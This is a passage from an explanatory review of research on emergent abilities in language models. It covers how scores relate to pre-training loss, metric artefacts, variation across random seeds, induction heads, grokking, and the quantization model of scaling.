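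Instruction tuning still has limits in very small models. *CLASS-IT* (2025) describes instruction tuning of models trained on about as much language as a person might encounter. The tuning helped somewhat when the models were then trained further on a specific task, but the improvement was less clear when they were tested without that further training. One possible reason is that learning to follow conversations and answer questions made the models worse at language in general, which is similar to what Wei, Bosma and colleagues had suspected.

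### Small models trained to reason

Work from 2025 and 2026 has greatly weakened the idea that reasoning requires 100 billion parameters. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model reached 94 per cent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

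*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) compares a small trained model with larger ones that had no special training for the test. All the models received the same prompts and could write at most 1,024 tokens per answer.

| Model | Algorithmic problems | Algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 17.5% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 63.3% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.3% | 66.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.7% | 84.0% |
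| GPT-5.5 | 77.7% | 94.8% |

Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model did worse than its 32-billion-parameter relative, as expected from its size. After training, it led the larger model by more than it had trailed before. The comparison favours the small model because it was trained for this kind of test, and the token limit may have lowered the scores of models that write longer solutions. The result shows that size alone did not determine performance on these problems, but it does not show that a 4-billion-parameter model reasons as well as Claude Opus 4.8 in general.

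Such training may bring out abilities that a model largely has already. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 91 per cent on GSM8K while training only 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, far too few to store the methods of arithmetic. This fits Bigoulaeva and colleagues' view that later training mostly draws on what a model learned in its original training. It also means that a low score before such training can badly underestimate what a model can do.

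Some small models also depend on large ones. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) reports that reasoning models with fewer than a billion parameters did better when trained on solutions written by larger models than when trained directly with reinforcement learning. Adding reinforcement learning afterwards brought no significant improvement. A small model may therefore be able to reason only because a larger one could do so first, in which case reproducing an ability takes a smaller model than developing it.

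Higher scores also don't necessarily mean better reasoning. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) tracks the internal states of models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters as they learn tic-tac-toe through reinforcement learning. Their performance improved dramatically, but the analysis suggests they got better at using information already in the prompt, not at reasoning beyond it. The result may not apply to mathematics, since tic-tac-toe is a very simple game, but it is a reason to test small models on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

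Parameter counts can also make a model's scale look smaller than it is. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, an 8-billion-parameter model reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 2.1 trillion tokens. If it trains on more text than that, it exceeds the survey's compute threshold for chain-of-thought prompting with far fewer than 100 billion parameters. The success of small models is therefore strong evidence that the ability doesn't require a minimum number of parameters, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't require a minimum amount of training.

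## Performance plotted against training loss

Training compute also has a weakness as a measure of scale. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens uses about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, as does a model with 32 billion parameters trained on only 140 billion tokens. A chart against compute puts both models at the same position on the horizontal axis, but they will generally not predict text equally well, because parameters and data affect the loss separately in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues.

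The alternative is to plot scores against the loss itself. A small model trained for a long time can then have the same position on the loss axis as a large one trained briefly. Wei and colleagues tried this in their 2022 survey, using perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss. A model with a perplexity of 9 has a loss of about 2.2 and is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among nine equally likely ones.

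"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plots the MMLU scores of Gopher and Chinchilla against perplexity on WikiText103, a collection of general text. The plot looks much like the paper's plot against compute, because the models trained with more compute also had lower perplexity. The comparison therefore could not show whether compute or perplexity was more closely tied to the MMLU score. The paper expects this correlation to weaken in future, for instance in models that look up documents and so reach a low perplexity with less compute.

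### Three models on one curve

Separating the effect of loss from the effect of size requires models of different sizes that pass through the same losses. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained three such models for *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, all on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens, and the one with 32 billion trained on 2.5 trillion. They saved and tested a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, about every 43 billion tokens.

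The 12 tests covered six kinds of task in English and Chinese: trivia, choosing a sensible continuation of a description, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exam questions and school maths problems. The exam questions came from MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, and the maths problems came from GSM8K and a Chinese translation of it.

On each test, the checkpoints of all three models fell along a single curve. On the trivia questions, for example, checkpoints with a loss near 2.0 had indistinguishable scores regardless of model size. When the researchers plotted the same scores against compute, the three models fell on separate curves on most tests.

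This result could have been different. Pre-training loss averages over all the training text, while a test score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the answers to particular questions. The 32-billion-parameter model could have been better at history than a smaller model with the same average loss, and worse at something else.

Developers usually make smaller parameter changes as training goes on, so a checkpoint from the middle of a run lacks the small final adjustments that a finished model has had. Du and colleagues therefore trained 28 more models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, and let each complete its own schedule on 33 to 500 billion tokens. These models also largely fell on shared curves.

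Most of the published results for Meta's LLaMA models and for Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints, showed the same pattern. The exception was the largest LLaMA, which did worse early in training than smaller models with the same loss. Du and colleagues suggest that smoothing in the published charts may have distorted those early points.

### The four tests with a threshold

On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval and two sets of maths problems), all three models stayed at chance level until the loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve. The models reached that loss after different amounts of training, so a single event in the training schedule probably doesn't explain the improvement.

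Du and colleagues think these four tests have a threshold because they are harder. The English reading comprehension test also gives the model solved examples and a list of options, yet scores on it rose from the beginning, so the multiple-choice format cannot be the whole reason. But difficulty alone does not explain why exams and maths problems share a threshold. They may depend on a common skill, which the experiment did not try to identify.

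There is much less evidence for the threshold than for the common curve. None of the 28 smaller models got clearly above chance on the four hard tests, and neither did the largest Pythia model. Meta had not published the LLaMA checkpoints or their scores on these tests. The threshold on the exams and maths problems therefore rests on three training runs, so it is unclear how much it would vary between random seeds.

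### The reply to the metric critique

A threshold in accuracy could still be a metric artefact, so Du and colleagues re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The first is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. This is a particularly useful check because growing caution cannot improve it. Suppose a model ignores the question and always gives the four options probabilities of p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄. If each letter is correct equally often, the average probability of the correct option is

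(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) / 4 = 0.25

whether the model puts everything on one letter or spreads its bets evenly. A rise above 0.25 means that the model has begun to connect questions with answers. On both tests, the rise came only after the loss passed the threshold.

The second metric, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold, but a model can improve its score just by spreading its probabilities more evenly across the options. Du and colleagues add up the squared errors for all four options, so a model that always gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. Their models did not beat that score until they reached the threshold.

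These results are strong evidence that exact scoring did not create the threshold on the two exams. They do not cover the maths problems, where the researchers report only exact match, the metric most likely to hide early progress. Du and colleagues also tested their models on three BIG-bench tasks that they say the survey classed as emergent, leaving out figure-of-speech detection because it had too few questions. They found a clear turning point on all three but did not repeat the check with continuous metrics.

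### How LaMDA's smooth curves fit in

Schaeffer and colleagues found that LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues reply that most of that smooth improvement was among models that still did no better than guessing. They think the published scores were divided by the number of options, which would put chance level at 0.25 for two options, 0.19 for four and 0.16 for five. This is a guess based on how low the smallest model's score would otherwise be. If it is right, only the largest LaMDA model beat chance.

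Both descriptions can be true of the same models, as four hypothetical models show. On each four-option question, a model assigns the probability in the third column to the option it ranks highest and divides the rest equally among the other three.

| Invented model | Accuracy | Probability of its favourite | Average probability of the correct option | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 25% | 64% | 25% | 0.95 |
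| Second | 25% | 52% | 25% | 0.85 |
| Third | 25% | 27% | 25% | 0.75 |
| Largest | 55% | 43% | 32% | 0.65 |

The Brier score improves by 0.10 at every step. The first two improvements come entirely from lower confidence, and the third comes from knowledge. Someone who saw only the last column would think progress was smooth and have no reason to expect the sudden rise in accuracy.

It is uncertain whether this happened in LaMDA. Measuring the probability of the correct option relative to the other options would help to settle the question, but measuring its probability alone would not. Du and colleagues cite work by Xia and colleagues on Meta's OPT models, in which the perplexity of correct options fell smoothly on almost all BIG-bench tasks, but so did the perplexity of incorrect options until late in training.

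### Emergence defined by loss

Du and colleagues use their results to revise the survey's definition. In their version, an ability is emergent if models with a higher pre-training loss lack it and models with a lower one have it. If chance level counts as zero, the score at loss L is

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where η is the threshold and f is any function that rises as the loss falls.

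The older definition follows as a special case. When every model in a family trains on the same number of tokens, its loss depends on the number of parameters N:

L = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model becomes, and N₀ and α are constants. Setting L equal to η and solving for N gives the size at which the ability appears:

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

With more training data, L∞ is lower and so is the required size. An ability can therefore seem to need a very large model in one family and a much smaller one in another. Du and colleagues cite the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute. They credit its larger number of training tokens and better-filtered data. Only the number of tokens fits neatly into the formula, because filtering the data differently can also change the threshold.

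Like the survey's definition, the new one covers an ability that improves very slowly. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík says that Du and colleagues shift the question from whether a metric is continuous to whether a score is better than guessing. But he argues that debates about loss thresholds, like those about metrics, miss what emergence is, and that a definition has to refer to what happens inside the network.

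### A bend or a jump

Berti and colleagues write that performance on the four hard tests "abruptly improved" once the loss passed the threshold, but Du and colleagues themselves write that it "gradually climbs". The curve they describe is flat at first and then slopes upward, which does not require a sudden leap from failure to success.

Even the bend may be less sharp than it looks. Suppose a model's MMLU accuracy exceeds chance by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 percentage points at six successive checkpoints. The margin doubles each time, with no sudden change at any checkpoint. But MMLU has about 14,000 questions, and luck typically moves a guesser's score by about 0.4 points. The first three margins would be hard to distinguish from luck, so the curve would seem to leave chance level at the fourth or fifth checkpoint.

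Scores on the GSM8K maths problems were probably rising before the loss reached 2.2, by amounts too small to see on the chart. The evidence is in the Spearman correlations that Du and colleagues report, which measure how consistently scores rise as the loss falls. A value of −1 means that a lower loss always goes with a higher score. For GSM8K the value is −0.975, almost the same as the −0.977 for the English reading comprehension test, on which scores rose from the start. For MMLU it is −0.80, which is what one would expect if scores fluctuated at random before the threshold.

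Even a bend in the MMLU curve is enough to make a forecast that extends its flat part fail, and the probability of the correct option would have given no better warning. The evidence from these exams supports the claim that earlier scores can fail to predict later ones, but gives little support to the claim that abilities arrive all at once.

### The same loss on different data

A loss of 2.2 has no general meaning, because the number depends on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens. Some text is easier to predict, so a developer can lower the average loss by adding more of it, without making the model better at anything else. Du and colleagues acknowledge that losses from different training datasets are not directly comparable, and suggest testing all models on one public set of text with a correction for vocabulary size.

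A common set of text would solve only part of the problem. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared over 6,000 checkpoints and measured their loss on the correct answers to standard tests. For models trained on the same data, the loss on general text closely predicted the loss on the answers. Model size made little difference to this relationship. Nor did it matter much whether the model was a Transformer, the design behind nearly all well-known language models, or Mamba, which works quite differently. This extends Du and colleagues' common curve to Mamba, which they had not tried.

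Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, although the researchers measured general loss on the same text each time. Even removing duplicate documents from one collection shifted the curve slightly. Two models can therefore predict a given sample of text equally well but score differently on a test because they were trained on different data.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the answers, not accuracy, so their work neither confirms nor refutes the threshold at 2.2. In their work, Mamba never beat chance on a set of difficult science questions, even though its loss on the correct answers kept falling along the same kind of smooth curve as on other tests.

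Continued training in a new language provides a more direct counterexample. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) further trained Llama 2, which had learned mostly from English, on Basque. The new training text was all Basque for one version and 20 per cent English for the other. The table gives the results for the 13-billion-parameter model. The last column shows results on Copain, a test in which the model must work out a simple rule, such as "pick the largest number", from solved examples.

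| Llama 2 (13 billion) | Perplexity on Basque | Accuracy on Basque tests | Copain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 13.66 | 29.5% | 49.2% |
| Basque and English | 2.82 | 42.5% | 47.8% |
| Basque only | 2.79 | 35.2% | 29.4% |

The version trained only on Basque was very slightly better at predicting Basque, but it scored 7 points lower on the Basque tests. Judging by the Copain scores, this was probably because it had lost much of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which the tests also required.

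In the 7-billion-parameter version, this damage occurred within the first few steps of training, long before the difference in accuracy became prominent at around step 3,000. It was visible early in a continuous metric, the perplexity of the answer options, which rose sharply at once, while the gap between right and wrong options stayed small. Including English in only the first tenth of training prevented most of the damage in Basque, so the order of the data mattered as well as the total amount.

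These results refute the broad claim that models which predict the language of a test equally well will do equally well on the test. They do not contradict Du and colleagues' central finding, which concerns models trained on one fixed data mixture. The two versions of Llama 2 were trained on different mixtures, and the researchers compared their perplexity only on Basque. The models' perplexity on English might have differed. The effect also depends on the starting model. Leaving out English lowered the score by less than 1 point with the newer Llama 3.1, which was already much better at Basque.

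A model could also start to acquire a new kind of knowledge with hardly any visible change in its average loss, because an average can hide what happens to a small part of the training text. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web pages. When the biographies' share of the mixture was below a critical level, the model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that level, it began to learn them, and the transition remained when the researchers used a continuous loss. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which training devotes first to whatever reduces the overall loss most.

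### Replications and an exception

The closest replication comes from much smaller models. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) studied how models learn to recall a sequence from earlier in the prompt and continue it. Larger models learned this after fewer training examples, but models of different sizes generally learned it at about the same loss. In one comparison, the smallest model learned it at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others. Different parts of the task had different thresholds, at about 0.065 and just over 0.1, so the shared threshold on the exams and maths problems is not a general pattern.

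A result from September 2026 fits the loss view less well. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that performance on its own tests swings back and forth during training. The swings remain when the score is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. If the loss falls steadily meanwhile, as it normally does, no single curve of score against loss can describe these tests. Ten common datasets, including maths problems and general knowledge questions, showed no such swings, which suggests that scores on the standard tests are unusually stable.

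### Using a threshold found afterwards

Du and colleagues found the threshold by looking at models that had already crossed it. A developer training a later model on the same data can use a scaling law to estimate when its loss will reach 2.2, and expect its MMLU score to start rising at that point.

Researchers could use a small model to predict the loss at which a large one will rise above chance. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did so at about the same loss as the 32-billion one, and took about one eighteenth as much compute. However long a small model trains, though, its loss stays well above what a large model can reach, so this method would miss abilities that appear only at those lower losses.

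Converting a threshold into a model size also magnifies small errors. Suppose α is 0.3 and the threshold lies 0.5 above the lowest loss attainable with the available data. If the true threshold is 0.05 lower than the developer thinks, the model needs about 40 per cent more parameters.

An ability that no model has yet shown has no known threshold. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) nevertheless presents Du and colleagues' work as strengthening the case that emergence can be forecast, because abilities follow loss more closely than size. Du and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that not everything a lower-loss model will do can be predicted from the scores of higher-loss models. They add that further thresholds are not guaranteed beyond the losses they studied.

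## Small models trained under controlled conditions

Most published scaling curves show one training run at each size, and the developers often changed the data along with the size. Small models need so little compute that a researcher can train hundreds of them. The researcher can change only the number of layers, or only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, and measure the effect. However, the tasks have to be simple enough for a tiny network to learn.

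### Hundreds of runs at each size

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, which scores an answer by its worst token, relies on this approach. The researchers trained small Transformers on two tasks. In the counting task, the prompt gives a start and an end, such as 5 and 9, and the model writes out the sequence. In the addition task, the model writes the answer backwards, starting with the units as people do on paper, and gets hints that show which digits belong together.

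The researchers trained the models on counting sequences of up to 30 numbers and additions of up to 35 digits, then tested them on sequences of 60 numbers and additions of 40 digits. A model that could handle only the lengths it had seen in training would therefore fail.

At each size, the researchers trained 250 models to count and 200 to add, changing only the random seed. They varied size by changing either depth, the number of layers, or width, the number of attention heads in each layer (these heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one). The addition models had either six layers with 1 to 12 heads each, or 1 to 12 layers with eight heads each. If these models have the usual proportions, the largest have about 40 million parameters, and GPT-3 has several thousand times as many.

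None of the smallest models could add 40-digit numbers. At many of the larger sizes, accuracy was high in some runs and low in others, with few in between, which is called a bimodal distribution. The models in both groups had the same architecture and the same kind of training data, so only chance determined which group a run fell into.

The successful group appeared abruptly when the models reached three layers or two heads per layer, which the researchers take to be the minimum capacity for the task. Beyond that point, the share of runs that scored above 20 per cent rose gradually with size, as did the average accuracy of those runs. The most common result, however, jumped from low to high accuracy, at a larger size than the first successes.

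### Why one run per size shows a jump

Suppose a successful run scores 90 per cent and a failed run scores 2 per cent, and the odds of success rise steadily over six model sizes. Two laboratories each train one model of each size.

| Invented size | Runs that succeed | Average of all runs | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 10% | 11% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 30% | 28% | 2% | 2% |
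| 4 | 50% | 46% | 2% | 90% |
| 5 | 70% | 64% | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 90% | 81% | 90% | 90% |

Both laboratories see a sudden jump, but at different sizes, and neither sees the steady rise in the third column. With these odds, a laboratory has a 58 per cent chance of getting a curve with one clean jump. In nearly all other cases, the score rises and then falls back at least once.

The real runs show the same variety. Among the counting models, seed 93 gave the most abrupt scaling curve and seed 205 the smoothest, as measured by formulas that BIG-bench's organisers had devised. The seed numbers themselves have no significance. A larger network needs more starting weights, so the same seed produces unrelated networks at different sizes, and each point on the "seed 93" curve is a separate random draw.

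Chance can also make a curve go down. As the counting models became wider, their average accuracy fell before it rose again, because for a while fewer runs succeeded. The successful runs kept improving throughout. Anyone who saw only the average would have concluded that wider models were worse at counting.

This account disagrees with both sides of the dispute over emergence. Each finished model either has the ability or lacks it, so the jump between two models is real, and changing the metric won't necessarily remove it. But the model size at which a laboratory sees the jump depends partly on chance, so it doesn't show how large a model must be to have the ability.

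### Checking the split with a continuous metric

Exact-match scoring could have created the two groups by turning small differences between runs into successes and failures. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in each answer. They did not use the average loss per token because one wrong digit makes a 40-digit answer incorrect but barely changes its average loss.

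The addition models still formed two groups, most visibly at sizes where successes and failures were both common. The counting models that failed were more spread out. These results rule out a cut-off as the cause of the split, but the metric is still strict, and averaging over all tokens might have made the two groups harder to tell apart.

An experiment with language models partly answers that objection. Training hundreds of them from scratch would have cost too much, so the researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained them further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for most mixtures, with a different seed each time.

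When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10 per cent they split into two groups, one still near zero and the other at or above 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. When MMLU made up more than a fifth of the mixture, all 80 runs scored around 25 per cent or higher. The larger model reached that level in every run when MMLU made up only 10 per cent of the mixture.

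This time the split also appeared in the ordinary loss on the MMLU answers, where a statistical test gave strong evidence against a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). The loss on the training text, which is the measure scaling laws use, had a single smooth peak, so the runs looked alike by that measure even though they differed sharply on MMLU.

The experiment tested knowledge less than the name MMLU suggests. A score near zero on a four-option test means that a model is not choosing any of the options, so the scores mainly separate models that learned the answer format from those that did not. All the runs also started with the same layers, already trained by Qwen's developers, so they show how reliably a damaged model recovers an ability, which may differ from how reliably a new model acquires one.

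### Larger models that choose the wrong rule

The researchers' third task was turning statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb instead writes "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The questions in the training data fitted both rules, so only the test questions could show which rule a model had learned.

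With one training mixture, the accuracy of three-layer models clustered around 70 per cent because they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong rule. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could have seen accuracy rise from 70 per cent to 100 or fall to zero.

If chance shifts the model size at which an ability appears from one training run to another, scores averaged over many models should change smoothly with size. Berti and colleagues describe a study that fits this prediction, in which Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones and found no sharp transition on any of them. But the models also differed in data, architecture and later training, any of which could shift the size at which an ability appears. Averaging would then hide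 jumps even if chance played no part, so the result cannot show which explanation is right.

### Induction heads

Jumps also occur within a single training run. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) traced one of them to induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier, an induction head makes "Potter" more probable after the next "Harry". This takes two layers. A head in the first layer records which token came before each token, and the induction head in a later layer uses that record to find what followed "Harry".

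According to the version of the paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread website, language models of every size with more than one layer changed abruptly early in training, producing a visible bump in the training loss. During this change, induction heads formed and the models acquired most of their ability to predict late tokens in a text better than early ones, which is how the researchers measured in-context learning.

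Olsson and colleagues checked that no planned change in the training settings coincided with the bump, and they saw the bump again when they trained some small models on different data. They also compared the models' predictions for the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the bump. When a repeated token was followed by a different token than last time, the models had become worse at predicting that next token. This is good evidence of copying, because a general improvement would not have made those predictions worse.

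Olsson and colleagues report strong causal evidence that induction heads are responsible for the better predictions in small models built only from attention heads. For larger models of the usual design, they report only correlations, so something else may have caused both the new heads and the better predictions.

Later experiments used artificial tasks to isolate the mechanism. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss fell suddenly to nearly zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99 per cent. Cutting the direct connection between the first-layer heads and the output at that point lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points. Those heads had contributed directly to the predictions earlier in training, so the model had switched methods.

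*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a small network to 19 quantities that change during training. Three of them grew much larger than the rest and together form an induction head. When the researchers let only these three change, the loss still dropped suddenly, slightly earlier than before.

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* presents evidence that learning a simpler method first delays learning a better one, which may explain why the loss stays level for so long before it drops. The models were trained to predict the next symbol in a sequence in which each symbol depended on the one before. They started by treating all symbols as equally likely, then learned to favour those that were common in the sequence, and later switched quickly to the correct method, which uses pairs of symbols.

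All of these changes appear in the cross-entropy loss, so scoring by exact match cannot have produced them.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. The standard example is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. Researchers train a network on some of the possible sums and test it on the others. As Hong and Hong (2025) explain in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Power and colleagues found that such networks first reached almost zero loss on the training sums while doing no better than chance on the rest. Much later, sometimes after hundreds of thousands more training steps, accuracy on the unseen sums jumped to nearly 100 per cent.

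A network can answer every training sum correctly by memorising the sums or by learning the rule, but the rule is more compact. The network can represent each number as an angle, like the position of a clock hand, so that adding two numbers becomes a rotation. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, can influence whether a network moves from memorising the sums to using the rule. The share of the sums used for training also matters.

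Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied the internal workings of networks during the long plateau. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, work of this kind shows that internal measures, such as how closely a network's representations match the circular pattern, can improve smoothly before test accuracy rises. The network is learning the rule throughout the plateau, but the rule does not yet determine its answers.

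This makes grokking less mysterious, but the next case is still hard to predict. Researchers have to know what mechanism to look for before they can measure how much of it has formed, and mathematicians already understood the rule for clock arithmetic. Nobody has an equivalent description of what a model needs to recognise a film from emoji. Finding the circular pattern in one network also gives no reason to expect a similarly tidy pattern in a model trained on ordinary text.

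Grokking may extend beyond arithmetic. Berti and colleagues cite work by Abramov and colleagues, who added facts to the training data to produce grokking on real-world questions that require combining several facts.

### A jump in a small Shakespeare model

Hong and Hong looked for a sudden change in an ordinary language model small enough to study closely. Their model has 3.6 million parameters and predicts Shakespeare's text one character at a time. They trained it with five random seeds, generated text at successive checkpoints, and counted a word as correct if it appeared anywhere in the training text.

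Between about steps 230 and 250, the average length of the correct words began to rise steeply from around 1.5 characters towards 2.5. The fragments "y" and "yo" gave way to "you". The number of different incorrect words peaked at around the same time and then fell sharply. The training loss showed no such change. Hong and Hong conclude that the model went through something like a phase transition, as when water boils.

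Hong and Hong's main evidence is the index of dispersion, a measure of how evenly the correct words are spread. They split the text into windows of 21 words, count the correct words in each, and divide the variance of the counts by their mean. If correct words occurred independently at a low, constant rate, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution and the index would be 1. The index for correct words started near 1 and ended well below it, while the index for incorrect words did the reverse. They treat this change as a sign that the model had reorganised.

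The exchange would happen in any model that gradually got more words right. Every window has exactly 21 words, so each correct word leaves room for one fewer incorrect word. If a share q of the words is correct and the words are independent, the count of correct words has mean 21q and variance 21q(1 − q), which gives

index for correct words = 1 − q

index for incorrect words = q

As q rises from 0.05 to 0.95, the first index falls from 0.95 to 0.05 and the second rises by the same amount, however slowly q changes. Both indices therefore measure the same thing, the share of correct words. The paper's other statistic, the distance between the counts and a Poisson distribution, largely repeats this information. A steady rise in q would not produce the brief reversal that the paper reports near step 250, but a temporary increase in errors would.

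Hong and Hong also say that their measures avoid the metric critique because they are continuous. Yet a word counts as correct only if every character is right, which is exact match applied to words. They describe their decoding as greedy, which would make the text change abruptly whenever one character overtakes another as the most likely. Schaeffer and colleagues would predict a smooth loss together with a sudden change in the text. The steep rise in word length appeared with all five seeds and may be real, but the study covers only one model size and gives little reason to think that anything inside the model changed suddenly.

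### Skills learned in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a three-step explanation of why the average loss falls smoothly even if abilities appear suddenly.

They suppose, to begin with, that predicting text depends on a large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. Next, they suppose that models learn the most frequently useful quanta first, since those reduce the loss most. Finally, they assume that usefulness follows a power law, so that the share of text that depends on the k-th quantum is

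p(k) ∝ 1 / k^(α + 1)

where α is a positive constant and ∝ means "is proportional to". With an α of 0.4, the hundredth quantum is about 630 times rarer than the first.

Now suppose that learning a quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever the text depends on it. After a model has learned the first n quanta, its remaining avoidable loss comes from all the rarer ones. Adding up their shares gives

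L − L∞ ∝ 1 / n^α

where L∞ is the loss of a model that has learned every quantum. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the result is a scaling law of the familiar kind.

When a model goes from 1,000 quanta to 1,001, its average loss barely changes, but its loss drops suddenly on the small share of text that depends on the new quantum. The smooth loss curve is an average over thousands of these drops.

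Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, the network receives 100 bits and must classify the number of 1s among three particular bits as odd or even. Additional bits indicate which subtask applies. The researchers trained simple networks with 10 to 500 neurons. On each subtask, the networks failed below a certain size or amount of data and succeeded above it, and they learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The average loss followed a power law.

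The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but little more, because the researchers built separate skills and power-law frequencies into the data. The curves against network size were noisier than those against data. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the starting weights may have influenced which subtasks a network learned, a possibility that recalls the experiments with random seeds.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" measured the loss of Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens to see whether real text behaves like the artificial problem. The models ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the parameters that store the vocabulary. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. The losses also didn't divide into solved and unsolved cases, unlike those on the artificial problem.

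Michaud and colleagues can explain gradual improvement by supposing that most tokens depend on many quanta, just as height depends on many genes. But enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve, so gradual improvement no longer counts against the theory. They acknowledge that it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth from the start. The few sharp drops don't settle the question either, because each model size had only one training run and some of the drops could be noise.

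They also tried to find the quanta directly in the smallest Pythia model. They grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters training would adjust to predict each one better, assuming that tokens in the same group rely on the same skill. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a numbered sequence. Under the theory, group size should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is compatible with the theory, but also with many others.

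The order of learning is also open to dispute. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a "Domino" model, in which skills are learned one after another and the time needed for n of them is proportional to n. In the quantization model, a skill's learning time is inversely proportional to its frequency. If the hundredth skill is 630 times rarer than the first, it takes 630 times as long to learn in the quantization model and 100 times as long in the Domino model. The two models predict different rates of improvement during training, even though both treat skills as separate units.

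### Tasks that need several skills

Many tasks, including the emoji film task, need more than one skill. If a task needs five skills, and each works with probability q independently of the others, then

probability of success = q^5

This is the same arithmetic as for an answer of five tokens. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) cites earlier work showing that smoothly improving skills can multiply to produce an apparently emergent ability.

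Changing the metric helps less here than it does with long answers. If a model can identify the emoji and has learned the plot but cannot retrieve the title, its answer may contain no evidence of the steps it got right. Each skill would need a separate test.

The formula can also describe differences between training runs. Suppose a finished model either has or lacks each skill, and q is the share of runs that acquire it. At q = 0.8, about a third of runs have all five skills and can do the task, while the rest fail on every attempt. The average over runs still follows q^5, but individual runs fall into two groups, as the addition models did.

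Real skills are unlikely to be independent. If the same runs tend to acquire all five, success is more common than q^5, and the curve is less steep. The quantization model involves no chance, and a language model can do the task only once it has learned the rarest of the five skills. It could therefore have the other four for a long time and still score zero.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites some recent evidence from training checkpoints that language models also learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. It adds that a sudden improvement on a task could come from one new computation or from several that the network acquired partly or together, and that the task score does not show which.

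### Training time and model size

The examples of induction heads, grokking and the Shakespeare model involve changes during the training of a network of fixed size. The scaling curves in the dispute over emergence compare finished models of different sizes. A sudden change during training can cause a jump in ability between smaller and larger models, but only under certain conditions.

Suppose a small model would suddenly acquire an ability after 400 billion training tokens and a large one after 200 billion, but the developer stops training both at 300 billion. On a chart of performance against model size, the ability would seem to require the large model, although the small one only needed more training. Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes share loss thresholds on exams, which fits this pattern.

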